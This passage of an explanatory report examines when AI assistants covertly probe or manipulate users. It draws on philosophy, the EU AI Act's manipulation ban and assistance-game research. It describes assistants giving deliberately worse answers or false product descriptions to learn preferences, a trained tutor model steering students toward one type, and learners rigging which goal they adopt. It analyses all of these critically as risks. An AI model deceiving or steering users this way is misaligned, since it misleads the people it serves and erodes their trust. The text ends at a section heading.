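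*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. According to the paper, researchers broadly agree that a deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Deception doesn't require a false statement. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes.

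### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't propose a single definition of manipulation by AI. They identify four properties that a definition might use:

- **Incentive:** the system would earn more reward in training by changing people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological states.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective.
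- **Covertness:** the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves someone worse off.

Carroll and colleagues raise problems with using incentives, intent, covertness or harm to define manipulation. A system may have an incentive that it never learns to act on. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. A person may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it or even that it is running, and it's unclear which of these makes its influence covert. Judging harm means deciding which changes in people are bad, and that quickly becomes political. Some researchers avoid this last problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn. Carroll and colleagues argue that reducing covertness or changing a system's incentives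 can prevent manipulation even if neither covertness nor incentives belong in the definition.

Intent separates deliberate probing from random exploration. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that does something covert and harmful while trying out actions. They say this behaviour seems accidental, even if the system's training rewards it. The random moves that the poker program StratFormer made in training were likewise exploration rather than deliberate probing.

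A planned probe can be intentional under a test that Carroll and colleagues cite, which their co-author Ashton based on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause it and stood to benefit. The simulator car that edged towards other drivers meets these conditions if the result is the driver's reaction. It compared several manoeuvres, predicted how drivers would respond to each and observed the response, and its objective counted the information gained as a benefit. This suggests that the car intended to provoke a reaction, but not necessarily that it intended to mislead anyone.

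### Making people easier to predict

Incentives also reveal a risk that is easy to miss. Carroll and colleagues describe a way to find incentives by drawing a diagram of causes. A system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For a probing move, the path is

action → person's reply → program's estimate → later reward.

If the person's hidden trait never changes, the program can gain only by learning about it. If the program's actions can change the trait, there is a second path:

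action → person's trait → later reward.

Suppose an assistant assigns equal probability to a user preferring short or long answers, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. It could remove that uncertainty with one well-chosen test, or by giving every user short answers until they came to prefer them. An assistant scored on its certainty about users would get the highest score either way, although the second method reveals nothing about what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar incentive for recommender systems, which can increase engagement by making people's behaviour more predictable.

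One could measure the damage by comparing how users changed with how they would have changed without the system. The result can depend on whether they would otherwise have had a rival assistant, a random one or none at all.

### Programs without intentions

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different layouts, notifications and content, and keeps whatever increases purchases or time spent on a site. It could end up with features that would clearly be manipulative if a person had chosen them for their effect, but no person did, and the algorithm has no intentions like a person's.

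One could conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. The philosopher Michael Klenk takes a position between these. He argues that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows those people good reasons to act, and an algorithm can lack that concern just as a person can. Another approach is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for a system's intention, including its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims and foreseeable effects.

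For assistants, holding designers responsible seems the most useful approach, because a company can find out what its product does to people and change it. Klenk's account also covers manipulation that nobody planned, but it is so broad that every poker bet would qualify, since a bet isn't meant to show the opponent good reasons for anything. Cicero is harder to classify. Its useful falsehoods, which nobody planned, look like manipulation through lack of care, but it is doubtful that they count as deception.

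### Six questions to ask about a probe

Taken together, these accounts suggest six questions that help to decide whether a particular probe is manipulative or otherwise wrong.

1. **Did the person agree to a contest whose rules allow it?** Misdirection in games may not be wrong at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Patricia Greenspan, another philosopher it discusses, argues that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, and those terms differ between rivals, colleagues and friends.
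2. **What is hidden?** It may be the action, its purpose, or the fact that a program is involved.
3. **Does the probe need a false belief to work?** If the person would react in the same informative way while knowing the truth, it doesn't.
4. **Could it change the trait it is meant to measure?** If so, the tester may end up shaping the person instead of learning about them.
5. **Who bears the cost?** Some testers pay for their own information, while others make the person pay.
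6. **Will the tester use the answer for or against the person?**

People who agree to play poker accept that their opponents will hide their purposes and try to fool them, but only during the game. If a casino studied a player's reckless calls to decide when to offer him a loan, he could fairly say that he never agreed to that. Agreeing to be fooled by other people also probably doesn't include agreeing to be fooled by a program posing as a person. Cicero's opponents in 2022 didn't know they were playing a program, which weakened their consent.

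### Five probes compared

The poker call, described at the start of the report, cost the caller an average of 5 chips. In the negotiation, someone who wants only hats also asks for the books, partly to see whether the other side objects. In Diplomacy, France falsely tells Italy, and nobody else, that it will attack Munich. If Germany rushes to defend Munich, Italy has probably passed the message on. The car edges towards the next lane to test whether a driver is paying attention. The assistant gives a user a worse answer than it could so that the user's reaction will show what they care about.

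| Probe | Agreed contest? | What is hidden | Needs a false belief? | Could change what it measures? | Who bears the cost | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing poker call | Yes | Its purpose | No | Yes, he may bluff less | The caller | Against him |
| Feigned interest | Unclear | What the negotiator wants | Yes | Yes, the books may seem worth fighting for | The other side, or both if talks fail | Against them |
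| False Diplomacy plan | Yes | The real plan | Yes | Yes, if Italy finds out | Italy and Germany, and France if caught | Against Italy |
| Car edging over | No | Its purpose | Only if the car doesn't need the lane | Yes, it may provoke aggression | Everyone nearby | Either |
| Worse answer | No | The whole test | Yes | Yes, the user may expect less | The user | Usually for the user |

The poker call is acceptable on nearly every account of manipulation, even though the caller will use what she learns to take her opponent's money. He sees the call, he needn't believe anything false, and she pays for the information herself. Planning to use information against someone is therefore not enough to make a probe manipulative.

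The false Diplomacy plan is deception by the usual definition, but it may be fair. People who think manipulation is only presumptively wrong can call the plan manipulation and say that the game removes the presumption, while people who reserve the word for wrongful conduct would have to call it something else. They may disagree only about the word, because no player has grounds for complaint either way.

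Feigned interest is harder to judge because bargaining has customs but no formal rules. It is manipulation on Noggle's account, since it aims to create a false belief about what the negotiator wants, and also on the view that manipulation is hidden influence. But the 2019 definition also requires a weakness in the other person's decision-making, and not knowing a rival's priorities is a normal part of bargaining. Greenspan's point about relationships seems to matter most here, because customers expect a used-car dealer to pretend to care about the floor mats, while a doctor who used the same trick on a patient would betray their trust.

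Whether the car misleads the other driver can depend on what its program rewards. Edging over usually signals that a car needs to change lanes, and if the car does need to, the other driver learns something true. But the simulator car's score rewarded information for its own sake, and a car that edges over only to collect information signals a need it doesn't have. The driver's strongest complaint may instead be that the car exposed them to danger without asking. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is always wrong for this kind of reason, because it infringes some other right. On her view, one can condemn the car's test without first deciding whether it was manipulative.

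The accounts disagree most sharply about the assistant. Suppose its test takes two minutes of a user's time, and what it learns saves ten seconds on each of the next hundred answers, for a net saving of nearly 15 minutes. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition under which an action harms someone only if they would have been better off overall without it, so by that definition the test does no harm. Anyone who thinks manipulation must be harmful would then have to conclude that the test isn't manipulative. On Noggle's account, the test is manipulative however much time it saves, because it depends on the user's false belief that the assistant is doing its best.

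Noggle's answer seems closer to how people would react. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, since manipulating people for their own good still strikes most as objectionable. The user also relies on the assistant to help, whereas the poker player expects his opponent to work against him. And when the assistant makes a probing move, the user gets the worse immediate outcome.

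### Is it only the use of information that manipulates?

One defence of probing is that gathering information is never manipulation in itself, because manipulation means influencing other people and learning something changes only what the learner knows. On this view, only what the learner does next can be manipulative, such as charging a customer more after discovering how urgently they need a part.

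This argument works well for passive observation. Someone who notices that a rival always folds to large bets hasn't influenced the rival. Watching people may invade their privacy, but that is a different wrong from manipulating them.

The distinction between gathering information and using it works less well for probing moves, which act on a person to produce a reaction. Suppose an assistant gives a user a poor answer to see how they respond. The user believes it is the best available and perhaps acts on it. The assistant has then misled the user before using anything it learned, and deleting its records would not change that.

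A defender can correctly reply that the fault then lies in the deception, which would have been just as wrong if the assistant had learned nothing from it. This supports part of the original claim, that learning about someone isn't manipulative in itself. But many tests are useful only if the person doesn't know about them. A user who knew that an answer was deliberately bad would have no reason to react naturally, so the tester can't run such a test without creating a false belief.

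Consent in advance would partly solve this problem. Users could agree to let an assistant sometimes test them without knowing when. They would still be misled about a particular answer, but they would have accepted that kind of deception, as poker players do. Their consent would have to be real, and a sentence buried in the terms of service probably wouldn't be enough. Frequent tests could also lead users to doubt every answer, which would change the reactions the assistant was trying to measure.

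### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright, in Article 5(1)(a). In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained how it reads the ban in the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. A practice is illegal under this article only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
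2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

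There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission says the ban should be read narrowly because the penalties are so severe. Its guidelines aren't binding, according to the announcement *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

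The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amendment added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and that the guidelines don't cover the new ones.

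For legal purposes, the Commission's reading settles the philosophical dispute over whether manipulation requires human intent. A system can break the ban without anyone intending it to manipulate people, for instance if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this point. Incidental manipulation doesn't break the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

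The Commission also recognizes that gathering information can be manipulative. In one of its examples, a game played through a headset that reads brain activity secretly trains players to reveal things like bank details. The ban can apply if this is likely to cause them significant harm.

### How a covert preference test would fare

Suppose a shopping assistant tests how much a customer cares about price by recommending a laptop as the best choice for them, even though it ranks another laptop higher. This test is covert because the customer doesn't know the recommendation is designed to reveal their preferences.

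The first condition is met, since someone is using an AI system. The second probably is too. The Commission interprets deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information that is intended to deceive people, or does deceive them, and that influences their behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. Calling the wrong laptop the best one fits that description, and the deception is hardly incidental because the test is planned.

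The third condition could be met even if this customer rejects the laptop. According to the Commission, the technique only has to be likely or able to cause the distortion. A minor influence isn't enough, but a false recommendation could well lead someone to buy a laptop they wouldn't have chosen with honest advice.

The test would most likely fall outside the ban because it doesn't meet the fourth condition, significant harm. A customer who overpays by $80 has lost money, but the Commission describes significant harm as a significant adverse effect on someone's health or finances. It tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The same kind of test could be illegal if the assistant deliberately gave a worse answer about combining medicines, or tested a confused older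 person with a risky investment.

This standard is hard to apply to very small harms that affect very many people. If a test wastes two minutes for each of a million users, the total is about 17 years of full-time work. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also says that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant, so this test would probably be allowed. Trivial losses can also add up for one person. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of someone who spends an evening scrolling and may miss only the chance to do the laundry, but who can lose years if it becomes a habit.

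Two of the Commission's examples resemble covert tests. In the first, companies send their staff fake phishing emails to teach them to recognise real ones. An AI system that does this may exploit people's biases without their knowledge, but the Commission says the ban doesn't cover it because the deception is temporary, useful and not significantly harmful. In the second, an AI system uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language. The Commission says this isn't manipulative if the system is transparent and users can freely choose whether to take part. A company that told users about its tests and let them refuse would therefore be in a much stronger position than one that kept its tests secret.

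A test that Article 5 allows can still break other EU laws. Data protection law requires companies to be fair and transparent about how they use personal data, which could include what a test reveals about someone. Consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to lead an average consumer into a transaction they wouldn't otherwise have made, even if the harm isn't significant. The laptop test is much more likely to violate this rule than Article 5, because the seller could be liable even if the customer overpaid by only a few dollars.

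## Theory of assistants: when asking beats testing

The law may forbid an assistant to mislead its users, but users would be safer if it also had nothing to gain by misleading them. Poker players and sellers gain from probing because they can use what they learn against the other person, but an assistant that pursues the user's goal can't gain that way. Whether it could still have a reason to run covert tests is partly a mathematical question, which researchers have answered for some simple models.

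### A goal that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an influential definition of the assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and has to learn more from what the person does.

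Neither player gets a bonus for teaching or learning, but both have reason to do so because a better-informed robot earns more for each of them. Shah and colleagues pointed out in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that this behaviour emerges from solving the game, so designers don't have to program it separately. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) saw neural networks develop their own ways of seeking information and answering questions.

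Suppose an assistant has to book a hotel and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants the quiet one and a 40% chance that she wants the central one. The right booking is worth 10 to both of them, a wrong one with no refund costs 30, and a question costs 1 in time and attention. Booking the quiet hotel immediately earns an average of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.

Doing nothing earns 0 and asking earns 9. The assistant should book without asking only if it is more than 97.5% sure. But if the user could change a wrong booking for a penalty of 2, the best plan would be to book the quiet hotel and see whether she objects to the confirmation, which she would read anyway. This earns 9.2 on average. An assistant unsure of a shared goal may therefore have reason to ask, wait, or act in order to learn, depending on how bad a mistake would be.

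The person can also give something up to inform the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Making two staples would earn her the most on her own turn, 1.02. But a robot that expects her to maximise her own turn's reward would infer a much stronger preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her turn, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

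What the robot should infer when she makes two staples therefore depends on whether she is teaching or just making what she likes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) says a distinctive feature of assistance games is that what a robot learns from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done with different preferences.

### Who pays for a probe

When the poker player made a losing call to see her opponent's cards, the chips she lost went to him. In an assistance game, a probe that lowers the assistant's payoff by 5 also lowers the user's by 5, and they share any later benefit. The user also has no reason to mislead the assistant, unlike the buyer who refused a high price to keep later prices low. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the assistance game as a signalling game, in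 which one player sends a message and the other acts on it. It differs from other signalling games in that the receiver tries to maximise the sender's payoff.

A shared goal makes probing more considerate, but doesn't rule it out. The previous section described a covert test that took two minutes of a user's time and later saved nearly 17. That test raises the shared reward, so an assistant that maximises this reward would run it unless it had a better option. A question that revealed the same preference in 20 seconds would be better, but only because it takes less of the user's time, since the reward as defined here puts no value on honesty.

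### Hiding information to learn a preference

*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's success depends on the person's true goal rather than their feedback.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without an error log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and the average gain is 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches the log on, even though the log may expose its failure. Earlier research cited in the paper found that an assistant trained to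 win approval can have an incentive to hide such errors.

But they also found cases where an assistant that fully shares the user's goals does best by hiding information. They call an action observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person strictly more information. One signal is more informative than another if anyone could produce the second from the first without further knowledge of the situation, but not the reverse. For instance, a full list of software is more informative than a shortened one, because anyone can shorten the full list but no one can recover it from the shortened version alone.

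An assistant can also interfere with what a user sees for reasons unrelated to probing. If it knows which software versions will work but has no way to tell the user, it can help her by hiding the others. Hiding information can also help someone who makes mistakes by simplifying the decision. For example, suppose a user chooses between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Their simulated user earns an average of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the manual sometimes shows that the values are close, which leads to more mistakes.

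The third motive is to find out what the user wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether the computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors, and a little about whether ordinary processors come from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference but will later have to choose a computer for her.

Neither of today's computers is a GPU machine. If the assistant describes them accurately, the user picks her favourite brand, and the assistant doesn't learn whether she wants GPUs, which matters more than her brand preference. The assistant can instead make one computer look like a GPU machine. It then learns from her choice whether she wants GPUs, but she no longer knows which brand she is picking.

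In this example, getting her favourite brand today is worth 1 and getting the right kind of machine later is worth 10. If each preference is equally likely, the average results are as follows.

| What happens | Her choice today | The assistant's later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant describes both computers accurately | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant makes one look like a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
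| She can state her preference at no cost | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false description is a probing move. It loses an average of 0.5 today and gains 5 later, and the user and the assistant get the same net benefit.

### What removes the reason to interfere

The assistant needs the false description because the user acts "naively". When her choice won't affect what happens next in the world, she picks whatever is best for her at that moment, even though the assistant could learn from her choice. A user who plays optimally could instead pick the first computer to mean "I want GPUs" and the second to mean "I don't", which also earns 10.5 without a false description. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal solution without interference always exists if the assistant has no information that the user lacks. But they consider the solution above implausible, because the user and assistant would have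 to agree on the code beforehand and the user would have to ignore her own preference between the computers.

A more practical solution is to let the user say what she wants. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both sides can send messages freely, there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant doesn't interfere and the user acts naively, taking what she sees at face value. If only the assistant can send messages, it can still have a reason to interfere.

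The theorem assumes that messages don't reduce the reward and that each side understands them. In the computer example, a question that reduces the reward by c brings the total to 11 − c, so asking beats the false description only if c is less than 0.5. If her favourite brand were worth 4 today instead of 1, the false description would reduce the reward by 2, and asking would be better whenever c is below 2. When a question and a test reveal the same thing, an assistant that maximises the shared reward should ask if the question reduces that reward by less than the loss it expects from the test.

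Emmons and colleagues defend the example by saying that an assistant with many decisions to make can't keep interrupting the user to ask. This defence is weak when one answer would settle all those decisions, as it would if the user always wants GPUs. It is stronger when every decision depends on a different preference.

### Why they call it interference

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because the user need not end up with a false belief. They prove that a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Suppose half of all pairs of computers include a GPU machine, and the assistant makes the other half look as though they do too. A user who knows this will correctly think there is a 50% chance that the GPU machine she sees is real, so the interference makes her less certain without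 giving her a false belief.

The test can work even then. If the GPU machine is real, a user who wants GPUs should pick it, and if it isn't, she can't tell which computer has her favourite brand. She therefore loses nothing by choosing as if the description were true, and the assistant still learns her preference.

Few users know an assistant's policy in this much detail, though. A user who trusts the description will be wrong half the time, and most people would say the assistant deceived her. The term "interference" suits the mathematical model, but an assistant that did this to ordinary users without telling them would be running a test that relies on their false beliefs.

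### Answers that the assistant can choose

Asking can also go wrong if the assistant can influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as a goal. Aiming to be a banker earns a reward of 10, because it is easy to achieve, and aiming to be a doctor earns 1. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

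Asking the mother is still the better choice for the child even if it reduces the reward by 1 whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. The child then gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking the father, and so accepts a penalty that serves neither goal just to end up with the easier one.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the system's actions can change which goal it expects to learn. In an unriggable process, the average

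Σ_h P(h | π) × (average goal learned after h)

is the same for every policy π, where h is a possible history of actions and answers. They also define a stricter standard. A process is uninfluenceable if the system only discovers facts about the world that its actions can't change, as when both parents are certain to agree.

In the simulation, the child was a program moving around a small grid, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program learned not to ask. Without asking, it counted both careers as equally likely to be right, so it went to the money and gave itself an average score of 4.9. Scored by the parents' answer of "doctor", it would have received −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

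Meeting only the weaker standard didn't solve the problem. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, asking either one led to the same average goal, so the program asked the father, who was closer. But the researchers had decided that the mother's answer was correct, and by that measure the program averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for a program that asked her.

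An assistant could rig its questions in similar ways. If short answers are easier to write, and it treats whatever the user says as the goal, it gains by asking "Shall I keep this brief?" when she is in a hurry. It may also gain by never asking about a preference that would make its work harder. In a standard assistance game it can't gain this way, because θ is fixed before play begins and an answer is only evidence about it. The assistant still needs an accurate model of how a question's wording and timing affect the answer.

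Armstrong and colleagues propose that a system should pursue the goal it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. For example, an assistant might aim for what the user would have said in reply to a neutral question, so that it would gain nothing from asking a leading one. But designers have to specify the default in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, as many users and developers will want to do.

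### A test that changes the preference

The assistance game also assumes that the person's preference stays the same while the assistant measures it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption and models a person's preferences at each step as depending on their previous preferences, the situation and what the AI system just did.

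In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100.

Suppose the system shows Bob ten conspiracy theories to find out whether he likes them. He dislikes the first and likes the other nine. If the system assumes that his tastes are fixed, it will probably treat the first reaction as a fluke and conclude that he likes conspiracy theories. He does by the end, but only because the test changed his tastes.

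More data won't help the system decide whether the test was good for Bob, because the answer depends on which version of Bob judges it. In the table, leaving him alone is assumed to score 0 by every standard.

| Whose judgement counts | Score for showing ten |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | +800 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 |

Asking Bob beforehand would have prevented the change, since he would have said no. But always following a person's initial preferences can also go wrong. If the system first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, he will say yes, and the system will have reason to keep him that way even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his initial wishes will encourage him to become one, and he will then hate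 it.

They compared eight standards for what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful in some cases. The most protective standard lets a system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by their own preferences, as with no system at all. Under this rule, the system would leave Bob alone. The rule might allow a brief comparison of two writing styles, because a user is unlikely to become someone who regrets having seen both.

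*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning methods for repeated assistance games. The methods allow the person's preferences to change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can adapt during the game.

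### Where asking falls short

Even when preferences are stable, people may not know them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who learns what she likes by trying things, while a robot sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it. Someone who chooses worse on her own can do better with the robot's help if her choices show more clearly what she has enjoyed so far. If the robot asked her what she liked before she had tried much, she would answer sincerely but could easily be wrong.

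Asking may also take too many questions. *AssistanceZero* reports that earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas its own task has roughly 10^400. If all were equally likely, identifying the right one would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no questions. An assistant facing that many goals has to learn mostly by watching what the person does, and save its questions for the points where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

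Some preferences show up only in behaviour. A user may say she wants thorough answers but read only the first paragraph. An assistant can often notice this by passive observation. If it can't, it can run an open trial, for instance by showing her a long answer and a short one side by side and telling her why.

Suppose an answer is worth 1 point more when its style suits the user, and she will need N more answers. The losses and success rates below are invented.

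| Method | Cost | Chance of finding the right style | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her | 1 | 70% | 0.7N − 1 |
| Open trial | 2 | 90% | 0.9N − 2 |
| Covert test | 4 | 95% | 0.95N − 4 |

Asking is best for fewer than 5 answers, the open trial between 5 and 40, and the covert test above 40. The covert test is best in the long run only because it is assumed to be more accurate than the open trial. If people react much the same way when they know about a comparison, the covert test is never best. The table also leaves out the effect of the user discovering the test. If discovery makes her doubt later answers enough to lose an average of 0.05 on each, the covert test no longer has a long-run advantage.

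## Assistants in experiments and in use: asking, testing and steering

An assistant built on a language model behaves in whatever way its training rewarded, rather than working out the best plan for an assistance game before it replies. If training rewards it for finding out what a user wants, the details of the reward determine whether it learns to ask, watch or provoke the user.

Ordinary training gives an assistant little reason to learn about its user. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people, or a program that predicts their ratings, would score highly. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, argue that this works badly when different users need different things. A single score at the end of a long conversation doesn't show which early question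 improved the result. A model can also score well on average by serving the most common kind of user, without ever learning who it is talking to.

### A reward for learning about the user

Wan and colleagues' method, CURIO, also pays the model after each turn. Training involves four language models. One is the assistant in training, another plays the user, and a third scores the finished conversation. The fourth, the user model, reads the conversation so far and gives a probability for each type of user. If u* is the simulated user's true type and b_t(u*) is the probability of that type after turn t, one version of the reward is

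r_t = log b_t(u*) − log b_(t−1)(u*).

Suppose there are four equally likely types. With logarithms to base 2, a question that raises the probability of the true type from 25% to 50% earns 1. A confusing exchange that then lowers it to 40% loses 0.32, and a good question that raises it to 80% earns 1. The total is 1.68, the same as for a single jump from 25% to 80%, so the model gains nothing by dragging out the conversation.

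Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewards of this kind make the best overall strategy easier to learn without changing it. The simulator car that tested drivers had no such guarantee.

In their first task, the model acts as a health adviser. It talks with a simulated user for several turns and then recommends an exercise strategy, which is correct only if it matches the user's hidden profile. CURIO raised the success rate from 68.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to as much as 87.5%. Wan and colleagues think that the ordinary model memorised links between superficial details and particular strategies, which failed with new users, and that the CURIO model learned to ask questions that distinguished between types of user.

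The other task is teaching simulated students, some of whom prefer stories and others hands-on work. Another language model, Gemini, compared pairs of lessons. All the rewards based on the student's true type made lessons fit the student better, but some made the conversation worse in other ways. With the logarithmic version above, Gemini also rated the conversations higher than those from ordinary training.

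Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, do without a separate user model. They trained small models to play 20 Questions, in which another model holds a secret word and answers yes or no. After each answer, they measured how much probability the questioner itself gave to the secret word. The reward for a turn is

r_t = outcome + λ max(log b_t − log b_(t−1), 0) + penalties,

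where the outcome is a reward for guessing the word, b_t is now the questioner's own probability, and the penalties discourage repeated questions, badly formatted ones and long games. The number λ sets how much learning counts. A value of 0.1 worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above.

| Training method | Correct exercise strategy (Wan and colleagues) | Secret word found (Auzina and colleagues) |
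|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 54% | 13.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without a reward for learning | 68.5% | 24.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for learning | 87.5% | 33.7% |

The 20 Questions figures are for a model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion, found the word only 14.4% of the time. Evidently, a model of that generation didn't learn to ask good questions just by being large.

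Because of the "max" in Auzina and colleagues' formula, the questioner loses no reward when the probability it assigns to the right word falls. It could in principle earn extra reward by letting that probability fall and then recover. The penalty for long games discourages this, and training was more stable with this formula than with versions that also penalized falls.

The skill carried over to other tasks. In a customer service simulation, the model had to find out which function of a product was broken. The model that had only imitated examples sent a long, undirected list of questions. The model trained on outcomes alone asked better questions but often got sidetracked. The model trained with the extra reward adjusted each question to the previous answer, and its success rate was 11 percentage points higher than the outcome-trained model's. It also did better in a test where a model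 asks about someone's background and preferences before giving advice.

### When certainty is easier to get than the truth

Both methods require a known right answer during training. Researchers have one when they write the user's profile or choose the secret word, but nobody can look up a real user's true type. A company training on real conversations might be tempted to instead reward the model for reducing uncertainty in its model of the user, using the information-gain formula from the driving experiments.

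When Wan and colleagues tried this, the teaching model did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. When a student asked for stories, it kept pushing hands-on work. They call this "controlling behavior" and explain it as an attempt to make the user model classify the student as a particular type. The reward depended only on the user model's confidence, so a confident mistake earned the same reward as a confident correct answer.

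Carroll and colleagues had warned of an incentive to make people easier to predict. In this experiment, the student's assigned preference never changed, so the teacher was manipulating only the measurement of it. The same behavior might do more harm with a real student, because someone who hears several times that practical exercises suit them best may start asking for them. The user model would then be accurate because the teacher had influenced the student.

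In the simulation, a reward based on the true type fixed the problem. With real users, the nearest equivalent might be asking them later whether the assistant understood them. That would take more effort than reading a certainty score, and it would fail if the assistant had already changed their minds.

### Do these models ask or provoke?

The behaviour these researchers describe is mostly open asking. A health adviser who asks someone how much free time they have isn't misleading them. 20 Questions allows almost nothing but open asking, because the answerer can only say yes or no and the questioner can't change the secret word.

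But CURIO's per-turn reward is calculated the same way for a question and a provocation. Suppose a fitness assistant needs to know whether a user gives up easily. It could ask, but many people would give a flattering answer. Or it could prescribe an exhausting first workout and see whether the user complains. If the complaint is more revealing than the answer, the workout earns the higher per-turn reward. The user's soreness counts against the workout only if the score for the whole conversation includes it.

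Whether a model would learn to test users covertly by provoking them depends on the simulated users it practises with. If they answer every question patiently and truthfully, the model has no reason to do anything but ask. More realistic simulated users, who exaggerate or don't know themselves well, would make asking less reliable and provoking more attractive. Improving the simulation could therefore make covert tests more likely, unless the developers also penalized the model for inconveniencing and deceiving users.

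### Picking out the users who can be influenced

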